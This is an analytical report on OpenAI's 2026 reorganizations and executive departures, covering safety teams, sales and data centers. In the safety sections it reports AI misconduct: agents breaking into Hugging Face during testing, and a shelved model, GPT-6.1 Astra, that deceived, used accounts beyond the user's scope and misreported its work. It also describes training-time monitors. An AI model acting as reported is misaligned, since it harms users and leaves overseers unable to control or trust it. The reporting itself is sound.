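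OpenAI described the reorganization as streamlining before its IPO, and Brockman said it would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

The remaining dispute is mostly about whether a team still exists when it has lost its own head and several people share its work. "Disbanded" is probably too strong if all of them report to Jain, because they still have a common superior whose whole job is safety. The change even removed a layer of management between the specialists and Jain. But "the only change" is too mild, because until July one person's only job was to assess catastrophic risks of every kind. After that, the most junior person responsible for all of those risks was Jain, who also ran the rest of OpenAI's safety testing and safeguards. On either account this was a reorganization, because the Preparedness staff got a new leader.

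OpenAI kept using the framework. On August 7, about a week after the Preparedness team's reported breakup, the company said that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, its next major model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would do more safety testing and pause internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. The Preparedness team had existed to make this kind of judgment, and The Next Web pointed out that OpenAI had not said who made this one.

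On the day it denied disbanding the team, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. It had written most of the original in December 2023 and now considered those rules out of date for models that could hack on their own. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error.

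OpenAI was also expanding the automated systems that monitor its models during training and testing. Staff would stop any process that set off an alarm unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This monitoring now competed with research and ChatGPT for chips. OpenAI estimated that it added about 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored work, so a training run on 10,000 chips would need the equivalent of another 2,000.

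### Where safety staff should work

OpenAI's executives and critics disagreed about how to organize safety work as well as about individual exits. Chen and Brockman wanted safety specialists to work closely with the people who build models, while critics wanted them in a separate organization that could overrule those people.

Chen's case depends on when safety specialists get involved. A team that first sees a model shortly before launch can recommend a delay or extra filters, but it can do little about how the model learned to behave. Specialists who work with the researchers from the start can ask for different training data or change what the training rewards. They will also hear about odd behavior sooner, because the people training a model usually notice it first. The Next Web made a related point in OpenAI's favor, that a central safety team can become a place where people file warnings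 instead of acting on them.

The July break-in strengthened this argument. The agents did their damage while OpenAI was still testing them, so even a perfect review before launch would have come too late. The protection had to be inside the research systems, and a monitor that can stop a training run within half an hour needs people who know those systems well. The argument also fits the outlook in OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, which says the company no longer thinks of AGI as a single moment but as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. If that is right, safety is continuous work rather than one big decision at the end.

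The case for a separate team rests on Glaese's responsibility both for research and for judging whether its results were safe. If the two conflicted, she could settle the matter herself, and Altman might never hear about it. A safety chief who reported directly to him could force him to decide and take responsibility. aidatumpoint argued in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* that this reporting line mattered more than how many safety leaders had left.

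An independent team also catches mistakes that the first team has missed. If two groups each overlook one dangerous flaw in ten, together they would miss one in a hundred, provided their mistakes are unrelated. But if the second group uses the same tests, shares the first group's assumptions and wants the same launch date, it will tend to overlook the same flaws. Separating the teams is supposed to prevent that, though it slows the work and duplicates some of it.

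The best evidence for this side comes from two OpenAI employees. At the end of September, the New York Times reported that they had emailed top executives months before the break-in to warn that the company's security was inadequate. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of the article, says that executives told them the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that OpenAI could release its models on time. OpenAI responded that it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reported problems. The two employees were close enough to the work to see the danger but lacked the power to stop the tests, and seating safety staff next to researchers does not give them that power.

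A company could have safety staff work in the model teams every day but report to someone outside research, who would also decide their pay and promotion. OpenAI's July structure put both the daily work and the reporting line inside Chen's organization, so the objection about authority is too strong to dismiss, even though Chen was probably right that safety staff had been getting involved too late.

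### Saachi Jain and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Jain became OpenAI's main public voice on safety within three months of taking the job. On a personal web page, Jain describes earning a doctorate at MIT, then researching deception by models and leading the team that trains models to be safe and reliable. Chen had made Jain interim head of safety in July while OpenAI looked for a permanent one. By mid-August a spokesperson was calling Jain "our head of safety", and news reports in September also omitted "interim" from the title.

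On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The Wall Street Journal had reported the decision earlier that day. The confirmation came less than four weeks after GPT-6 Astra's release and on the eve of OpenAI's annual developer conference. In *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, Gangwar (2026) wrote that people had expected the new model to be much better at handling tasks without human help.

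The model also fell short in that area. Jain said that it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. It had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception, and it went beyond what users had asked for without checking with them. Jain described a trade-off between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness", in a statement quoted by Sunil (2026), in *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns*. An agent that asks permission at every obstacle is of little use, but one that never asks may use accounts or programs it wasn't told to use and then give a misleading report of what it did.

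OpenAI's decision to give up a planned launch while competing hard with Anthropic is evidence against the harshest view of the July merger, that safety staff inside research could no longer block a product. But it doesn't show that Jain could have stopped the launch over the objections of Chen or Brockman. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because businesses are unlikely to pay for an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. A model that customers loved but that was dangerous in a way they couldn't see would be a harder test of the structure.

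David Krueger of the University of Montreal, who supports a pause in AI development, welcomed the decision but told Al Jazeera that nobody understands AI well enough to build it safely. Kate Devlin, a professor at King's College London, objected that technology companies were still deciding what was safe. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

### Dismissals and a resignation in October

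Three days after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the break-in, and Jasmine Wang was a program manager. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

The three answered on October 8 with a joint letter. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that they denied leaking the concerns, published in The Information on September 1, about whether OpenAI could properly monitor Astra. They wrote that abrupt dismissals like theirs were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past".

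Korbak and Wang said OpenAI had given them different reasons for their dismissals. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside research firm auditing the incident, and said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He learned of his dismissal in a meeting with the head of safety, the title OpenAI was using for Jain. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was opening an executive's email. According to Wang, OpenAI had granted access to the email for recruiting, and its IT staff had not acted on a request to remove that access.

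OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct and clear violations of its policies on handling information. It did not connect the dismissals with METR or the break-in. Without the details, an outsider can't tell who is right. A company that trains powerful models has good reason to enforce strict rules on information, and the three former employees have an interest in defending their conduct. But two of them had investigated OpenAI's most embarrassing safety failure, and their colleagues could easily conclude that such work was risky for their careers, whatever the true reason for the dismissals.

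David Robinson, who said he had led the writing of the safety reports that accompany OpenAI's major launches, resigned at about the same time. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that the company's culture was "broken". He objected to iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. Robinson argued that this guarantees occasional failures, and that "the scale of those failures is growing as systems get more capable".

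Robinson wanted AI companies to run more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy so that one mistake could not cause a disaster. He wrote that in three and a half years at OpenAI he had never met a colleague with experience in that kind of work, and that he had seldom had time to push for big changes himself because he and his colleagues "were so busy sprinting". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reported OpenAI's response that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it was improving its monitoring and work with outside evaluators. TechCrunch, which first described the essay in detail, reported no link between his resignation and the dismissals.

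Robinson's criticism is different from the one about reporting lines. An independent safety chief would not have given him more time, and OpenAI could hire engineers from aviation under any structure. His criticism also makes Chen's July memo look worse. Chen treated faster training and shorter release cycles as a reason to coordinate safety work better, whereas Robinson thought the speed itself was the problem.

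### Brockman's plans and doubts about release

In November, The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety* connected Brockman's push to sell cybersecurity products with a coming conflict over safety. A model that can find weaknesses in a customer's network for the customer to fix can also find them for an attacker, and OpenAI had slowed Astra in August because of these skills. Brockman would naturally want to sell them to businesses, while Glaese and Jain had to decide how much of them customers could safely have. Still, a headline about a coming conflict is weaker evidence than an account of one that has already happened, and Brockman had publicly supported "more robust" safeguards in August.

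Later that month, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Axios did not say how many. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

Staff at the two companies were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Jain had said in September that OpenAI wanted its models to be safe inside the company too but set "an extremely high bar" for those it shipped to users. Keeping a model internal would protect customers from it, but the July break-in had started with models that OpenAI was still testing. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

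## The August departures in sales and data centers

In two weeks of August 2026, OpenAI lost its former chief operating officer, its revenue chief, its head of sales for the Americas and its head of data centers, while it was also reorganizing its safety teams. The first three had worked on selling AI to businesses. OpenAI needs those sales to pay for its data centers, and it can't sell more than the data centers can deliver.

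| Exit became public | Executive | Job | Time at OpenAI | Public explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 11 | Brad Lightcap | Special projects | Eight years | To "start something new" |
| August 13 | Denise Dresser | Chief revenue officer | Eight months | "To pursue other opportunities" |
| About August 20 | Kaylin Voss | Vice president of sales for the Americas | Five months | None reported |
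| August 24 | Chris Malone | Head of data centers | 17 months | None |

### Lightcap's farewell

Lightcap announced his departure on X and in a message to staff. He did not say what he would do next, only that he was "not going far" and that it involved "a few important new things the world will need to get right". Forlini (2026), in *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker*, reported that Lightcap planned to stay for a few more weeks and wrote that it would be a major shock if he joined a rival lab.

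No insider is known to have contradicted Lightcap's account, but it leaves out that he lost the operating job in April. He said he had been thinking about things outside OpenAI for the past few months, roughly as long as he had spent on special projects. He may well have wanted to start something new because his old job was gone.

Lightcap may also have had less financial reason to stay. OpenAI had recently let employees sell some of their shares in a buyout, and two former employees told Forlini that many people had made around $10 million. Forlini guessed from Lightcap's seniority that he had probably made much more. Shares in a private company are usually hard to sell, so executives often wait for an IPO before they leave. A buyout weakens that incentive, especially when the IPO keeps being delayed.

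### Two accounts of Dresser's exit

Two days after Lightcap's announcement, OpenAI (2026) named Dali Rajic, president and chief operating officer of the cybersecurity company Wiz, as its new chief revenue officer. It thanked Dresser for building the sales team and said she would leave after a transition period. Dresser presented the exit as her own choice, writing on LinkedIn that she had "made the difficult decision to leave OpenAI in the coming weeks", according to Axios.

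Later reports said that OpenAI, not Dresser, had decided she would leave. Garfinkle (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's new revenue chief has a simple mission* that a Fortune colleague's sources suggested the company had let Dresser go because it wanted to take the job in a different direction. In November, The Information reported that Brockman had called Dresser in August to tell her that her time at OpenAI was ending.

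The timing supports the later reports. OpenAI announced Dresser's exit and Rajic's appointment on the same day, and a company rarely recruits such a senior executive within a few days. If Brockman called Dresser in August, OpenAI had probably been talking to Rajic for some time. *Who is Dali Rajic, OpenAI's new chief revenue officer?* (Forlini, 2026) cited a CNBC report that the OpenAI investor Josh Kushner had introduced Rajic to the company, and a source who said Brockman then decided to hire him. Dresser's statement could still be narrowly true, since an executive who learns she has no future at a company may agree to resign.

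Brockman's reasons for wanting a change are less clear. One anonymous source told Axios that the recent departures were a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. The source did not say who had underperformed, and the departures in the article included Simo's, which was medical, and those of several safety leaders. Dresser's results did not look poor from outside. OpenAI's annualized revenue from business customers had risen 32% in July, and The Information wrote that the company had seen promising growth. OpenAI had also given her a prominent public role, and she had recently interviewed Altman on stage at an event on AI in business.

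Brockman may have been comparing OpenAI with Anthropic rather than with its own past results. Axios reported that Dresser had helped the company catch up with the competition, and that Brockman now wanted it to be the leading supplier of AI to businesses. He also had little time to judge her work. According to Forlini, Brockman took over the revenue organization in early July, about five weeks before OpenAI announced Dresser's successor. By then Dresser had worked under Lightcap, Simo and Brockman in turn, and Simo had been on leave the whole time Dresser reported to her.

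Sources give Dresser's tenure as either eight or nine months. OpenAI named her on December 9, 2025, just over eight months before it announced Rajic. The Stack's figure of less than nine months is compatible with both.

### Voss resigns and the sales staff get another boss

About a week later, Kaylin Voss resigned as head of sales for the Americas. The Information's *Key OpenAI Sales Executive Kaylin Voss Resigns* attributed the news to a person familiar with the matter. Voss had been chief revenue officer of Slack, which Dresser used to run, and had followed Dresser to OpenAI in the spring. Forlini relayed a report that Voss was returning to Salesforce, Slack's parent company.

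Voss most likely left because Dresser did. Senior salespeople often follow a boss they trust, and a new revenue chief usually brings in his own people. In July, Voss told Fortune how her team was dividing business customers into groups such as retail, telecommunications and manufacturing. She did not sound like someone about to leave, though she probably would not have told a reporter if she were.

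OpenAI had already lost two other people who led its sales to businesses. James Dyett, the head of sales, left for the venture capital firm Thrive Capital in the spring. Barret Zoph left in June, five months after returning to the company.

Dresser had overseen a commercial organization of roughly 1,200 people. Current and former employees there told Forlini that years of constant change had exhausted them. Such change can hurt sales as well as morale. A large customer may take months to agree to a contract, and if its contact at OpenAI leaves or moves to other customers, a replacement has to learn what the customer wants and what OpenAI has already promised. OpenAI acknowledged the high number of leadership changes but said it was similar to other fast-growing companies and had a strong group of senior leaders.

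### What Rajic was hired to do

OpenAI said Rajic would build the "revenue operating system" it needed for its next phase of growth, meaning a sales organization whose results managers could measure and predict. Rajic, who was 53, had spent most of his career building such organizations. He joined the software company AppDynamics in 2012, rose to chief revenue officer and helped pitch it to investors for an IPO, but Cisco bought it for $3.7 billion the day before its shares were due to start trading. He then worked at two cybersecurity companies, Zscaler and Wiz, the second of which Google bought for $32 billion.

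According to Forlini, Rajic treats selling as more of a science than an art and follows a method called MEDDPICC. The letters stand for eight things a salesperson should find out about a possible deal:

- **Metrics:** the benefit the customer expects, in numbers
- **Economic buyer:** who controls the money
- **Decision criteria:** how the customer will compare suppliers
- **Decision process:** who has to agree, and in what order
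- **Paper process:** the legal and purchasing steps before a signature
- **Identify pain:** the problem the customer wants to solve
- **Champion:** someone inside the customer's company who argues for the purchase
- **Competition:** the other options the customer is considering

Suppose a bank's programmers love Codex and want it for the whole company. Under MEDDPICC, the deal is still weak if nobody at OpenAI has met the executive who controls the budget or knows how long the bank's lawyers will need, even though a salesperson might consider the sale nearly certain. When hundreds of salespeople answer the same questions about every deal, their managers can estimate the next quarter's revenue much more accurately.

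Rajic also applies the method to salespeople, tracking early signs such as the number of first meetings and product demonstrations to predict within a few months who will succeed. A former colleague told Forlini that when people fall short, "you don't hesitate, you move them out of the business".

Good forecasts would help OpenAI decide how much computing power to reserve, which had reportedly worried Friar. They would also help if OpenAI went public, because public companies usually tell investors what revenue to expect, and their shares can drop sharply if they miss. MEDDPICC would help most with large, negotiated contracts. It would help less with customers who pay for what they use and can cut back or move to Anthropic within weeks.

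Rajic may differ less from Dresser than OpenAI's language implies. One of Dresser's former employees said that Dresser had also pushed for reliable and detailed reporting. She traveled constantly to meet possible customers, and OpenAI expected Rajic to travel frequently as well. His clearest advantages were his experience preparing a company for an IPO and his knowledge of the cybersecurity business. Jyoti Bansal, who had hired him at AppDynamics, told Forlini, "If OpenAI is behind on enterprise, he is definitely the guy." Another source wondered whether Rajic would still be at OpenAI in 12 or 18 months.

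Rajic started on August 24 and in September recruited Brian McCarthy from SpaceX as vice president of worldwide sales, a new position. McCarthy had worked under Rajic at AppDynamics and had joined SpaceX only a month earlier, when it bought the coding company Cursor. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI hires Brian McCarthy from SpaceX as its VP of worldwide sales*, also cited a source who said Rajic had recruited two sales executives from the data company Snowflake. Dresser had likewise relied on a former colleague, Voss. Hiring former colleagues can help a team work well sooner, but the team can also break up quickly when its leader leaves.

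### Selling cybersecurity

Businesses use the models in Daybreak, OpenAI's flagship cybersecurity program, to look for weaknesses in their own software and networks before attackers find them. On August 10, three days before it announced Rajic, OpenAI expanded Daybreak into several levels of access. Such levels let a supplier reserve its most powerful tools for customers it trusts.

Voss had already told Fortune in July that cybersecurity was a big focus for her team, so Rajic did not start that push, though he was well suited to lead it. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* treated the sales departures and Brockman's interest in cybersecurity as one story. The connection is partly convincing, because OpenAI replaced Dresser, the former head of a messaging company, with Rajic, who had spent seven years selling security software. But Dresser's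 team was already selling that too, so the focus on cybersecurity can't fully explain why she had to go.

Brockman argued that companies had little time to prepare. He pointed out that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were only months behind the best models at hacking, and he expected one due at the end of August to make the threat much worse. If he was right, companies needed to use the strongest models to find and fix their weaknesses before attackers had models nearly as good. The warning was reasonable, but Brockman was also in charge of selling models for this purpose.

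On September 3, the day it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI invited roughly 300 security leaders to its headquarters. Axios' *OpenAI convening security leaders ahead of cyber announcement* (2026) reported that Brockman was expected to offer public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as water systems, wider access to OpenAI's tools. OpenAI streamed part of the event to other potential customers. The registration page, *Intelligence at Work*, advertised demonstrations of models that help security teams find and fix weaknesses faster.

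OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face less than two months earlier, which probably both helped and hurt the sales effort. The break-in was strong evidence that the models could find weaknesses people had missed, but a security chief might hesitate to let an OpenAI model into a network full of confidential data. Rajic could expect customers to ask how OpenAI would keep its agents within their limits, which Jain's safety staff were better placed to answer than a salesperson.

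### The reorganization behind Malone's exit

On the day Rajic started work, OpenAI confirmed that Chris Malone, its head of data centers, had left. The Wall Street Journal had first reported his departure that morning. Malone had joined in March 2025, soon after OpenAI announced Stargate with Oracle, SoftBank and the investment firm MGX. He had previously spent nearly five years at Meta and almost 12 at Google (Oladimeji, 2026, *OpenAI's Head Of Data Centers Chris Malone Departs Amid Leadership Changes*). Neither Malone nor OpenAI gave a reason for his exit.

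The best explanation for the departures is a series of changes that began with a new plan for Stargate. OpenAI originally wanted to build and run its own data centers, but it reportedly had trouble financing them and working through a joint venture. On March 16, 2026, The Information reported that the company had decided to rent more servers from large cloud providers instead. It had also appointed new leaders and divided its computing work into three groups, for data center design, commercial partnerships, and managing the sites it was using.

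Sachin Katti took over Stargate around this time. He had been chief technology and AI officer at Intel before he joined OpenAI in November 2025, and Bloomberg's *The Former Academic Guiding OpenAI’s Trillion-Dollar AI Buildout* (2026) noted that he had spent much of his career at universities. Katti reported to Brockman, OpenAI's president, and several managers who had worked directly for Brockman now reported to Katti.

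Three of Stargate's early leaders soon left. Bloomberg's *Former OpenAI Stargate Leaders Plan to Join Meta Platforms* (2026) reported on April 11 that Peter Hoeschele, Shamez Hemani and Anuj Saharan were going to Meta. Hoeschele had helped start Stargate, Hemani had worked on computing strategy and business development, and Saharan was another leader in the computing organization. None of them is known to have explained the move publicly. Hoeschele had reportedly been one of the managers placed under Katti, and OpenAI had given up much of the plan he helped launch.

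Malone stayed for another four months, but his role shrank further. According to the Wall Street Journal's account, summarized in TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues*, he began reporting to Katti instead of Brockman. By the time he left, OpenAI had divided his responsibilities among three people. Uday Ruddarraju led the data center team, Brent Mayo ran construction and delivery, and Spas Lazarov, a former director at Apple, led engineering.

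Ruddarraju was the new chief technology officer for computing whom OpenAI would not name and whom some reports mentioned as if he were a fourth person. Kulkarni (2026), in *Uday Ruddaraju Appointed CTO, Compute At Microsoft-Backed OpenAI*, had reported in July that Ruddarraju announced the appointment himself on LinkedIn.

OpenAI's explanation focused on the organization rather than Malone. A spokesperson said the company had "recently reorganized" its infrastructure teams "to support the scale and pace of our work", and Outlook Business quoted the company as saying it had a "strong, deeply experienced data center team in place". A TechCrunch analysis, which InternetUA published in Ukrainian, inferred that a senior manager might leave after suddenly dropping several levels in the hierarchy, but Malone has not confirmed this. Brockman told the Wall Street Journal that because of the attention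 on OpenAI, "every departure gets scrutinized in a way that it doesn't otherwise".

### Renting, leasing and building

The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms its data centre chief left as it pivots to leasing* linked Malone's exit to another change of plan. OpenAI was reviving projects to lease entire data centers, led by other people. An AI company can get computing power in three main ways, and each requires different leadership skills.

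| Method | What the AI company does | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting servers | Pays a cloud provider for the use of its machines | Fastest to start | Depends on the provider's prices and spare capacity |
| Leasing a facility | Takes over a whole data center that someone else has financed | More control without paying for the building up front | Long payments, even if demand falls |
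| Building | Finds land and power and oversees construction | Most control over design | Slowest, and needs the most money early |

OpenAI was still building data centers, although The Next Web interpreted the change as a move from construction to purchasing, which would have made an expert in building them less important. It was planning a $30 billion data center in Georgia, which Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation*, described as the first site OpenAI had designed and led itself. In Ohio it was going to lease a huge campus, for which Nvidia had guaranteed up to $105 billion in rent and power payments. Because OpenAI was building, leasing and purchasing at once, it still needed someone with Malone's experience, but it had apparently decided that this person would no longer run the whole data center effort.

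### Why data center managers are hard to replace

OpenAI was already short of computing power for both research and products, so a problem in its data centers would affect the whole company. The computing organization is responsible for OpenAI's infrastructure plans and for making sure the company can train and run its models, according to CNBC, as cited in *Sachin Katti leaving OpenAI “to build something new”* (Kumar, 2026).

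The Next Web argued that losing a data center chief is riskier than losing a revenue chief. A new sales leader can take over existing negotiations within a few months, but a data center depends on agreements with utilities, planning authorities and builders that take years to complete. Those agreements rely heavily on one manager's unwritten knowledge, such as which utility official can speed up a grid connection.

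Delays are also expensive. If OpenAI and its partners borrowed the full $30 billion for the Georgia site at 8% a year, each month of delay after they had spent the money would cost about $200 million in interest, and the chips inside would lose value as newer ones came out. Electricity is often the cause, because a finished data center full of servers is useless until the grid can supply it. By August the job involved much more than constructing buildings, and OpenAI was advertising for someone to lead its electricity trading.

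The number of exits posed a greater risk than Malone's departure alone, since OpenAI had handed his work to others before he left. Within five months, OpenAI had lost Malone, the three managers who went to Meta, and Keith Heyde, who had been its infrastructure chief. As a result, many of the people who had negotiated the first Stargate agreements were no longer there to carry them out.

### Katti leaves in October

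Less than two months later, on October 14, OpenAI put all its computing and data center work under Ruddarraju, and Katti announced on LinkedIn that he had "decided to move on to build something new". His last day would be November 15, and he would then advise the company. Katti listed projects he was proud of, including contracts for more than ten gigawatts of new computing capacity. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

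No anonymous source has contradicted Katti's account of his exit. The timing was odd because he had led Stargate for only about seven months and its largest sites were unfinished. But he remained for another month and stayed on as an adviser, which suggests he left on friendlier terms than Dresser did. His successor, Ruddarraju, already knew the work. Ruddarraju had joined OpenAI in July 2025 from Elon Musk's company xAI, where he worked on a 100,000-chip cluster that trained the Grok 3 model.

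The October change reversed part of the March reorganization by putting one executive with a technical background in charge of design, partnerships and sites. The managers who ran the business side under Katti kept their jobs. Ruddarraju told Bloomberg that Katti had done "an incredible job maintaining the commercial partnerships" and said he would now have to spend more of his own time on them. Katti had also run GPT-Infra, a three-month-old business that uses OpenAI's models for work such as designing chips. Richard Ho, who led the development of OpenAI's own chips, took over that business.

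## How many reorganizations, how much rivalry, and how unusual

On August 15, 2026, two days after OpenAI announced a new revenue chief, the Financial Times published an article about turmoil among the company's executives that included a count of the year's reorganizations. Other outlets repeated the claim but gave different counts. The Chinese news sites 凤凰网科技 and 环球网 reported nearly six reorganizations since January, while 华尔街见闻, a financial news site, reported nearly five.

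The English phrase "nearly half a dozen" would explain the difference, since one translator could render it literally and another as about five. This is a guess, but if the two versions conflict, nearly six is safer, because 华尔街见闻 made a mistake elsewhere in its summary. It gave Lightcap a tenure of under a year, although he had been at OpenAI for eight years.

None of the three summaries lists the reorganizations or defines the term. This matters more than the difference between five and six, because a reorganization can be anything from a new structure for the whole company to a new manager for seven people.

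### Fifteen changes between January and October

OpenAI reorganized at least 15 times in the first ten months of 2026, counting changes announced together as one. Under the fairly strict definition used here, a reorganization is a change in who leads a team or function, or in whom its leader reports to, so a departure alone does not count.

| Date in 2026 | Function | Who gained authority | Who lost it or moved |
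|---|---|---|---|
| January | Business products and advertising | Zoph, Raji | Lightcap |
| By February | Mission alignment | Leaders of the teams that took in its staff | Achiam |
| February | Preparedness | Scandinaro | Nobody known |
| March | Computing and Stargate | Katti | Managers who had reported to Brockman |
| March 19 | Overhaul of the main products | Brockman | Simo |
| April 3 | Operations, sales, government work and marketing; products during Simo's leave | Dresser, Kwon, Friar, Brockman | Lightcap, Rouch, Simo |
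| April 17 | OpenAI for Science | Sottiaux and several research leaders | Weil |
| May 15 | All products | Brockman, Sottiaux, Alexander | Simo |
| July | Revenue and other business functions | Brockman, Friar, Kwon | Simo |
| July | Safety | Glaese, Jain | Heidecke |
| End of July | Preparedness | Jain and separate leaders for each risk | Scandinaro |
| By August 24 | Data centers | Katti, Ruddarraju, Mayo, Lazarov | Malone |
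| August 13 | Revenue; life sciences | Rajic, Jiao | Dresser |
| September | Worldwide sales | McCarthy | Nobody known |
| October 14 | Computing and data centers | Ruddarraju, Ho | Katti |

Twelve of these changes happened before the Financial Times published its article. The data center change was probably a thirteenth, because OpenAI called it recent on August 24 and Ruddarraju had announced his new job in July. Either total is about twice the newspaper's number.

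The two counts are easy to reconcile if the newspaper counted only large reorganizations. Six stand out by mid-August: Simo's January memo, the new computing organization in March, the April reshuffle, the product merger in May, the safety merger in July, and the summer handover of the business side from Simo to Brockman and then to Rajic. The last had barely begun when the article came out, so "nearly six" would be fair. Including the smaller teams would bring the count closer to 13.

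Even 15 is probably too low, because it covers only what OpenAI or reporters made public. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in July, according to The Information. The table also leaves out Voss's arrival in the spring because it is unclear whether anyone ran sales in the Americas before then.

The changes were spread unevenly. The sales and business side went through four between April and September, so a salesperson could have been on a fourth leader. The safety teams also went through four over the year, products and computing went through three each, and the science group went through one. Friar stayed in charge of finance, and Chen and Pachocki stayed in charge of research, so a researcher training language models could have had the same leaders all year.

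Simo's leave alone gave most of the employees in her part of the company a different senior executive in April. Her part included about two-thirds of the staff, or roughly 3,000 people based on the company's size in July.

Brockman gained authority in four of the 15 changes, more than anyone else, and Simo lost authority in the same four. Her illness explains much of this shift, but not the first change in March, which OpenAI announced while she was still working. Axios reported in August that Brockman had been building his own team of leaders.

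Several people who gained authority in 2026 soon lost it. Zoph left five months after he returned. Scandinaro led Preparedness for about five months, Dresser ran the enlarged sales organization for four, and Katti ran Stargate for seven. These short tenures are better evidence of instability than the total number of changes. A growing company can make 15 changes in a year, but it would not normally plan to replace the people it chose so quickly.

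### What the anonymous sources said about rivalry

凤凰网科技 claimed in its headline that executives were competing for Altman's attention. The article's source for this is one unnamed person familiar with the distribution of power inside OpenAI. That person also described intense internal politics and said Simo was still in control.

OpenAI told the newspaper that it was moving at an extraordinary pace and was not afraid to make organizational changes. In that answer, the company conceded and defended the frequent reorganizing but did not address the claim that executives were competing for Altman's time.

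The claim is still plausible. Only Altman could settle a disagreement between research and products, so an executive who wanted more chips or a bigger role had good reason to make their case to him first. The three executives who shared the business side while Simo, their boss, was on leave also had overlapping jobs, so they would probably have competed for Altman's attention even if they got on well.

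The February complaint that work had become "increasingly political" for some researchers slightly supports the remark about politics, but the complaint was about how computing power was allocated, not about the most senior executives.

Most of the year's other reported conflicts had a clearer subject and named the people involved.

| Conflict | What it was about | Who described it | Answer on the record |
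|---|---|---|---|
| Tworek and Pachocki | Computing power and staff for continuous learning | Several unnamed people; partly Tworek | Tworek said his plans did not fit OpenAI's priorities |
| Research leaders and staff outside language models | Computing power | Current and former employees | Chen said most computing power went to long-term research |
| Friar and Altman | The date of the IPO and spending on servers | Unnamed sources of two newspapers | Two joint denials |
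| Brockman and Dresser | Whether Dresser should keep the revenue job | Unnamed sources of two outlets | Dresser called leaving her own decision |
| Simo and her successors | Whether she was still in control | One unnamed person | OpenAI said she was only advising |
| Executives around Altman | His attention | The same unnamed person | None on this point |

The disputes over computing power have the strongest evidence. Ten current and former employees spoke to the Financial Times in February, and their complaint was specific enough for Chen to answer it. The economist Tom Cunningham's complaint was about the purpose of research. In a farewell message quoted by TechBriefly (2026), he described a "growing tension" between rigorous analysis and informally promoting OpenAI. He had no reported rival inside the company.

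Friar's disagreement with Altman over the timing of the IPO is the best-known case. Outlook Business' *OpenAI IPO Tensions* described the two as having clashed, but a disagreement about timing is not necessarily a rivalry. Friar was never reported to want Altman's job, and Altman later moved closer to her position.

Rivalry usually means that two people want the same position or resource. Tworek and Pachocki come closest to this, because both wanted scarce computing power for their preferred research, but they also had a scientific disagreement that one of them had the authority to settle. Brockman and Dresser were not equals, since he was her boss when he decided to replace her. No source in these reports names two executives competing for the same job.

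Brockman and Simo are the most obvious candidates for such a contest, because he ended up with most of her work. OpenAI said in May that the two had worked together on the product changes. A company would say this whether or not they got along, but nobody has contradicted it, even anonymously.

OpenAI's history makes rumors of rivalry easier to believe. 24matins' *OpenAI secoué par une vague de départs au sommet* (2026) noted that Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* describes Brockman as a disruptive presence despite his major contributions to projects such as GPT-4. It also linked him to the internal rivalries that preceded Altman's removal in 2023. Reporters and employees who remember that crisis may be quicker to see a power struggle in an ordinary job change. The older conflicts were real, but they are weak evidence about what Brockman did in 2026, when he worked with mostly different executives.

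### New posts before leaving

According to 凤凰网科技, insiders had noticed that some executives, such as Lightcap, Weil and Achiam, moved to new or loosely defined posts before they left OpenAI. If the pattern held generally, such a move would be an early sign that an executive was going to leave.

| Executive | Earlier job | New post | Time in the new post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin Weil | Chief product officer | Head of OpenAI for Science | About seven months |
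| Joshua Achiam | Head of mission alignment | Chief futurist | About five months |
| Brad Lightcap | Chief operating officer | Special projects | About four months |

Weil's post was new but not vague, since he had his own staff and product. The company seems unlikely to have set up a research group just to ease out one executive.

Although Lightcap's title was vague, he led the launch of the OpenAI Deployment Company, a joint venture that sends engineers into businesses to help them build AI systems, according to 설 (2026) in *상장 앞두고 또 떠났다"⋯오픈AI 고위 임원 '줄퇴사', IPO 영향 촉각*. He left soon after the venture started.

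Achiam fits the description best. He went from leading a team to being a futurist, and it is hard to tell from that title what he was supposed to decide or deliver. OpenAI closed his old team at the same time, so he could not have gone back to it.

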